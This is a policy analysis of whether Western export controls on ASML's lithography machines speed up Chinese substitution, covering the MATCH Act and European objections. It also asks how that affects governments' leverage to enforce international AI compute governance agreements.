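To measure the effect of the controls, you would need to know how far China would have got without them. Nobody can observe that, but there are comparisons that come closer than simply pointing to a new Chinese machine. One would be to compare types of equipment under control with types that are not, before and after a rule:

effect = (C_after − C_before) − (U_after − U_before)

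C is the yearly gain, in percentage points, in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market for controlled equipment, and U is the same for uncontrolled equipment. Suppose C rose from one to four after a rule, while U rose from two to three. The rule's estimated effect would be two points a year, because one of the three extra points in C would probably have come anyway.

Governments restrict the machines that China finds hardest to make, so slow progress on those machines may have nothing to do with the restriction. This problem affects Bernstein's review of the 2015 targets, which found that China would probably beat its goals for chip design and manufacturing but could miss those for equipment and materials. Allen thinks the complexity of each technology predicts progress better than the controls do. That is a good reason to doubt that controls alone determine China's progress, but it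 does not show that they have no effect.

YMTC's campaign creates another problem, because companies that fear future controls also replace equipment that is not yet restricted. This would raise U as well as C and make the controls look less important than they are. It also means no single date separates "before" from "after". Market share is also a poor measure for immersion lithography, where Chinese companies could make years of progress in the laboratory while their share stayed at zero.

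### Three policies with different effects

The ban on EUV machines does not send customers to ASML's Chinese competitors, since there is no Chinese EUV machine to buy. Its main effect on development is to deny Chinese engineers machines they could study and learn to run. The Shenzhen team had to make do with salvaged parts. The ban probably made the project more urgent, and China began offering signing bonuses to experts abroad in the same year, 2019. But Beijing already had a deadline for domestic EUV machines, so the loss of access probably slowed the project more than the added urgency sped it up.

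The acceleration argument applies much better to a ban on new immersion DUV machines, because Chinese chipmakers still buy these machines from ASML and a Chinese company, Aishengna, is ready to sell them an alternative. The ban would leave Aishengna with almost no foreign competition. At first, it could meet little of the extra demand, because its planned output is far below what China buys from ASML. Aishengna would benefit more from chip factories' willingness to spend time making its machines work.

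In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), the pseudonymous engineer who estimated the size of China's fleet and has specialized in lithography for 30 years, makes a stronger version of this claim. The engineer argues that continued sales of some immersion machines would keep any Chinese rival out of the market for good. The main example is Nikon, which builds immersion machines as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced factories. On this view, Washington has no need to hurry, because China's present machines will become obsolete while ASML's sales hold back any replacement.

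Nikon's experience shows how reluctant factories are to switch suppliers. But Nikon has had to persuade companies that were free to choose ASML, whereas Beijing and Huawei can use money and pressure to get chipmakers to adopt a Chinese machine. SMIC is already testing one, even though ASML still sells to China. Foreign sales probably delay domestic machines, but the claim that such sales block them forever is too strong.

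Ending servicing is a different matter again, because it affects the hundreds of immersion machines that Chinese factories already run.

### What would happen without ASML's engineers?

Opponents of a servicing ban fear that it would let Chinese toolmakers study the machines. The engineer values the fleet at more than US$25 billion and argues that once ASML leaves, Aishengna could service the machines and copy them part by part. The data that the machines generate would be even more valuable. ASML uses it to improve its designs, and even the factories cannot see it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that unnamed critics of the bill also worry about copying.

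There is some sense in this. IO+ puts the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which is at least as much as Aishengna's registered capital. If Chinese companies took over the work, they would earn some of that money and learn how the machines fail. But they do not need a servicing ban to begin copying. Graduates on the EUV project are already taking DUV parts apart, and Allen describes aggressive reverse engineering of Western equipment as part of China's existing strategy. Knowing how a part fits together also does not mean being able to make it, and ASML's departure would not automatically give anyone access to the data it keeps from its own customers.

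Supporters of a ban expect the machines to deteriorate first. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts think the machines in the most advanced factories would stop working within a year.

That deadline looks too firm. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and many would stay and find new employers. Getting parts would be harder. An immersion machine needs a new laser periodically, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing RSLaser could replace them, and unauthorised suppliers would offer other parts. Factories could also strip some machines to keep the rest running. The fleet would then shrink gradually instead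 of stopping all at once.

ChinaTalk still considers lithography the most vulnerable part of a Chinese chip factory. Chinese companies make tools for etching (removing material from a wafer) and deposition (adding it) that are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but they have no comparable lithography machine. If the ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

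Both sides could be right at different times. A servicing ban could reduce China's chip output within a year or two and still help Aishengna build a better machine in the 2030s. How much the ban helped would depend on whether the factories kept enough machines running to learn from them.

### The MATCH Act as a test

Congress is now close to combining the last two policies. Republican Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill gave American officials 150 days to persuade allies to match US controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally refused, officials would have to apply American controls to its machines, on the legal basis that they contain American technology or components.

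The original bill covered every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay, and would have stopped sales throughout China except to existing foreign-owned factories. It defined servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. It also treated Chinese toolmakers' sites as restricted facilities, so allied companies could not legally supply them with components containing American technology. The drafters were evidently trying to slow substitution as well as chip production. This version would have expired after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as nearly permanent.

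Baumgartner scaled the bill back within two weeks. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that his substitute kept the nationwide ban on immersion machines but removed many other restrictions. Companies would still need licences to service equipment in restricted factories, but officials would no longer have to refuse those licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce.

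Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, *S. 4281* (2026), on 13 April. ChinaTalk found it identical in substance to the House version, but with more emphasis on incentives for allies. The two versions seem to have differed on servicing by November, when the pseudonymous engineer wrote that the Senate version would cut it off.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would add the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed on 3 December. Negotiators had settled on the softer servicing rule, under which ASML would need American permission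 to service restricted machines. As of 4 December, the combined defence bill had not been published and the MATCH Act was not yet law.

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to deny China "chokepoint" machines that it cannot build itself, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office. They also want ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the same limits as American toolmakers, which already cannot service advanced Chinese factories. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, answered the acceleration argument by telling the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out, IO+ reports. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further and said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That is wrong as stated,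 because China would keep the machines it has.

European governments object mainly to Washington deciding for them. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made the case to Congress in June and called it "exceptional" that he had to. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes with approval the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, who said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch parliament then took the unusual step of writing to Congress itself, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that his cabinet would write too. He called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary given existing rules, Nieuws.nl's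 *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports.

These objections are independent of the acceleration argument, but they affect whether the bill would work. In 1982 European governments told their companies to ignore American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ASML could also face penalties in China, which adopted rules in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

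The argument that controls speed up substitution may apply better to the compromise on servicing than to an outright ban. Allen warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including Chinese investment in substitutes, but few of the strategic benefits. If Washington grants most servicing licences, Chinese factories will keep their machines running but know that any licence could be the last. They will then have good reason to give Aishengna's engineers time on the production line.

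## Would faster substitution shorten the time for enforcing AI rules?

Faster substitution would shorten the time in which other governments can use ASML's machines as leverage over Chinese chip factories. It would have much less effect on leverage over factories outside China, which make most of the world's AI chips. So far, governments have used this leverage to slow China down, but nobody has used it to enforce rules on AI.

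*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for compute governance. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold and a regulator can count. Large AI projects need thousands of chips, in data centres that use too much power to hide easily. Very few companies control the supply. Some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier, while the goods that the world's nuclear exporters jointly restrict exports of have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

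EUV lithography is one of those steps, so ASML could set conditions for AI companies that never deal with it directly. ASML would require the chip factory to accept the conditions and pass them on to the chip designer, which would then pass them on to the AI company.

### Proposals to use ASML

Just before Washington's October 2022 controls, the American columnist Matthew Yglesias suggested regulating AI through ASML (*At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, 2022). He worried that strict rules for American companies alone would let less careful Chinese companies win the race. Companies in both countries needed advanced chips, and the factories making those chips needed ASML's machines.

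Campaigners have since turned this into a demand. In December 2025 about 25 people protested in Amsterdam with PauseAI (2025), a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They asked the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium, accept independent verification and require the same of their own business customers. In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the newspaper De Volkskrant that only organisations developing AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's best machines. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, Paul van Gerven (2026) shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can restrain AI.

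ASML may also be able to switch its machines off remotely. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg report that the company had assured the Dutch government it could do this at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, if China invaded. A shutdown would stop a factory from making new chips, but every AI chip already in a data centre would keep running. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* therefore goes too far in concluding that in some ways the pause button "is already built".

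The most detailed plan offers chips, rather than chipmaking machines, as the reward. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would first register advanced chips, then audit who holds them, then require security features on the chips themselves. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last phase. An international agency would check each member's AI regulation, and China could buy advanced chips if it passed.

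Most warnings that pressure could destroy this leverage concern chips or export controls in general, not ASML. Sastry and colleagues say that denying China chips gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would be "incredibly challenging" but could weaken compute governance over time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the same point about domestic chip production, although they want governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a similar warning that Chinese companies can respond to American semiconductor controls by designing American technology out of their products.

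Ball (2025) makes the strongest claim, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the American chip controls have worked reasonably well, but that each further measure gives rivals more reason to build their own computing industry. He considers such an industry inevitable and thinks compute governance will stop working as a tool of foreign policy once rivals have one. Even if he is right, compute governance could still be worth having if it works for ten years.

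An unsigned comment in AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* applies the warning directly to ASML. It responds to an opinion piece calling for an EU export ban on ASML's machines to force a pause in AI. The comment objects, without evidence, that a ban would speed up chip programmes in both China and the United States.

Belfield concedes that his proposed agreement would encourage Chinese substitution. He replies that existing export controls already do so, and that most assessments put Chinese independence years or decades away. He wrote that before the reports of the Shenzhen EUV prototype and Aishengna's immersion machines, so estimates of decades now look less reliable.

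### Denial, offers and threats

Leverage over China's behaviour depends on the difference that behaviour makes to its access:

L = V(comply) − V(break)

Access to ASML gives China a reason to keep to an AI agreement only if the access it gets by complying is worth more than the access it gets by breaking the agreement. Permanent denial removes that difference, because China gets no access either way. It can leave China with fewer chips, but it gives Beijing no reason to follow any rule. An offer of machines or servicing in return for verified commitments makes complying worth more, and a threat to cut off existing supplies makes breaking the agreement worth less. Substitution weakens both the offer and the threat, because access to ASML is worth less to a factory that can buy a good Chinese machine.

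Threatening to stop EUV sales to China would be useless, since ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. Offering to start sales might still win concessions. The Dutch government approved EUV exports to China in 2018, before American officials lobbied against them, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Gill (2025), in *Trump Aide David Sacks Warns Against Loosening ASML Export Curbs*, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, said in 2025 that China had again asked for looser controls on chip technology. Beijing clearly still wanted access, but that doesn't mean it would accept inspections of its AI industry in exchange.

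Washington might also refuse. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Veldkamp's disclosure by calling the EUV restriction the "single most important export control". China could also use an EUV machine to make military chips, and its engineers could study it. ASML would need to keep some control after delivery, most likely by supplying parts and service only while China complied.

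China has a lot to lose if it is cut off from immersion DUV machines, because it still buys new ones and depends on ASML to service hundreds of others. Washington was already urging the Dutch to end servicing of sensitive machines in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but ASML's engineers continued to work in China. Ending that servicing therefore remains available as a threat, but the threat only influences Beijing if Beijing believes that compliance will keep the supplies coming.

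Several governments want to use the threat of halting lithography sales for different purposes. Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban* describes a proposal to stop DUV exports if talks over Chinese rare earths fail. The MATCH Act would end new immersion sales on national security grounds. If China could lose access to the machines over rare earths or military chips anyway, keeping to an AI agreement would do much less to protect its access. Governments could ban sales and later offer to resume them, but Beijing would have reason to doubt that the resumed sales would last.

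Holding back on export controls would not restore Beijing's trust either, because Beijing has already seen how vulnerable it is (CER 2024). China also has less reason to accept AI rules in exchange for chips it can buy without them. In 2026 Washington approved sales of some high-end Nvidia chips to China, Tom's Hardware reports.

It is uncertain whether smaller powers can use a chokepoint like ASML at all. *Challenges to Chokepoints* defines their leverage as the ability to change or constrain the decisions of leading powers. That ability comes from the latent risk that the smaller powers will use the chokepoint as a weapon, but researchers have not tested how well this works in practice.

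### Factories outside China

Chinese substitution does not directly weaken ASML's hold over TSMC, Samsung or Intel. That would require a Chinese company to export machines good enough for these chipmakers' factories, and the chipmakers' governments to allow the purchase. The chipmakers have no reason to buy a slower Chinese machine while ASML keeps supplying them.

This distinction matters because most AI computing takes place outside China. Boekestijn (2026), in *Wat gebeurt er als Europa de snelheid, schaal en impact van AI*, cites figures from Daan Juijn of the Arq Foundation, a think tank, that give the United States 70% of the world's computing power, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 10%. The figures are second-hand, but even if they were off by several points, the United States would still have by far the largest share. A rule meant for the largest AI developers would have to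 bind American companies first, which depend on chips from TSMC.

The Netherlands could probably impose AI rules through ASML only with Washington's support. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) argues that Europe should use ASML's machines and servicing to bargain for access to American AI models, but he admits this would be hard. Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. ASML needs technology from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company. The United States could also develop its own EUV machines. A cut-off would hurt both sides, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

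### How long would the window last?

The possible loss of time over Chinese factories is easiest to see with a hypothetical calculation. Let E be the year from which governments could enforce an AI agreement, S the year in which China could do without ASML, and a the number of years by which controls bring S forward. The window is then:

W = S − E − a

Suppose governments could enforce an agreement from 2030 and China could do without ASML by 2035. Governments would have five years to enforce the agreement while China still needed ASML. If export controls brought substitution forward by three years, they would have two. A three-year delay in reaching the agreement would shorten the period by the same amount.

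The start date depends on what the agreement needs to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspections as possible now. Meters built into chips to count their calculations are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. An agreement that relied on them would have a window of at most two and a half years if substitution did not speed up, and no window if it sped up by three years.

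ASML's leverage would fade over several years, so its end date is less sharp than the formula suggests. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as how long a country would need to carry out a prohibited activity, such as secretly making advanced AI chips. Chinese DUV machines that could print 7-nanometre chips would shorten China's breakout time well before the country had a commercial EUV machine.

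Supporters of denial can reasonably reply that a ban might reduce China's chip output long before Chinese machines can replace ASML's. Suppose that China could make 100 units of AI chips a year from the start of 2027 if ASML kept supplying it. A ban cuts that to 50 units a year until the start of 2032, when Chinese machines restore full output, three years earlier than they would have been ready without the ban.

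| Chips China has made since 2027 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 300 | 800 |
| Ban halves output until 2032 | 150 | 550 |
| Ban cuts output by a tenth until 2032 | 270 | 750 |

With the strong ban, inspectors would have half as many Chinese-made chips to track when the agreement began, and China would still be behind in 2035. Governments would have exchanged a longer period of leverage for stronger leverage. With the weak ban, they would have given up three years of leverage for very little. The exchange makes sense for a government that mainly wants China to have fewer AI chips, but less for one that needs Beijing to keep an agreement and must have something to offer in return.

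Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that supports moderate controls. In the model, very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival get around them. Governments cannot use the model to determine whether current policy is too strict or too lenient.

### How far do chip limits still constrain Chinese AI?

Chinese AI companies also use chips made outside China. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how these companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before restrictions took effect, bought others through resellers and subsidiaries, and rented foreign chips remotely. iFlytek and SenseTime, both under American sanctions, used a cloud provider to access restricted Nvidia A100 chips. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules then allowed, and partly compensated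 with efficient software.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware controls are futile, but for lithography their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Chinese companies got around the limits on Chinese factories. The companies still depended on ASML, because the Nvidia chips they stockpiled, smuggled and rented all come from factories that use its machines. Restrictions on machines in China cannot stop companies from getting chips in these ways, so closing those routes would take rules on chip sales and cloud computing.

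Chinese factories can also do more with the machines they have. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which trail the best foreign chips but are useful for AI. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the world's advanced chips in 2022. That share has probably grown, but the estimate suggests that a country with few advanced production lines could still make many AI chips if it prioritised them over phone chips. It would also need high-bandwidth memory, and PauseAI notes that the leading makers of that memory use EUV machines too.

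The best test of the lithography controls would be the total performance of the AI chips China makes each year. Juijn's 15% figure instead measures computing power already in place, including imported chips. This implies that Chinese-made chips provide less than 15% of the world's total computing power.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than that share suggests. Ansari cites an assessment by Cheung that Chinese models have closely matched leading American releases within months. Chip limits have not stopped China from building strong models. However, the comparison covers only released models, and a model's performance does not show how many copies of it a country can run. Ball reports that supporters of the controls now defend them as a way to limit how widely China can use AI, even if they cannot prevent it from training a frontier model.

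Future methods could loosen the limits further. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that restrictions on AI chips would lose their purpose if progress came mainly from better algorithms or more data, though it predicts that large training runs will remain necessary. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, which makes a training run harder to find. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

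Lithography controls could substantially help enforce a cap on a country's total computing power, since making new chips still requires lithography machines. They would do very little to enforce a rule against a particular model, because its developer could train it on existing or rented chips, and nobody could recall the weights once they were public.
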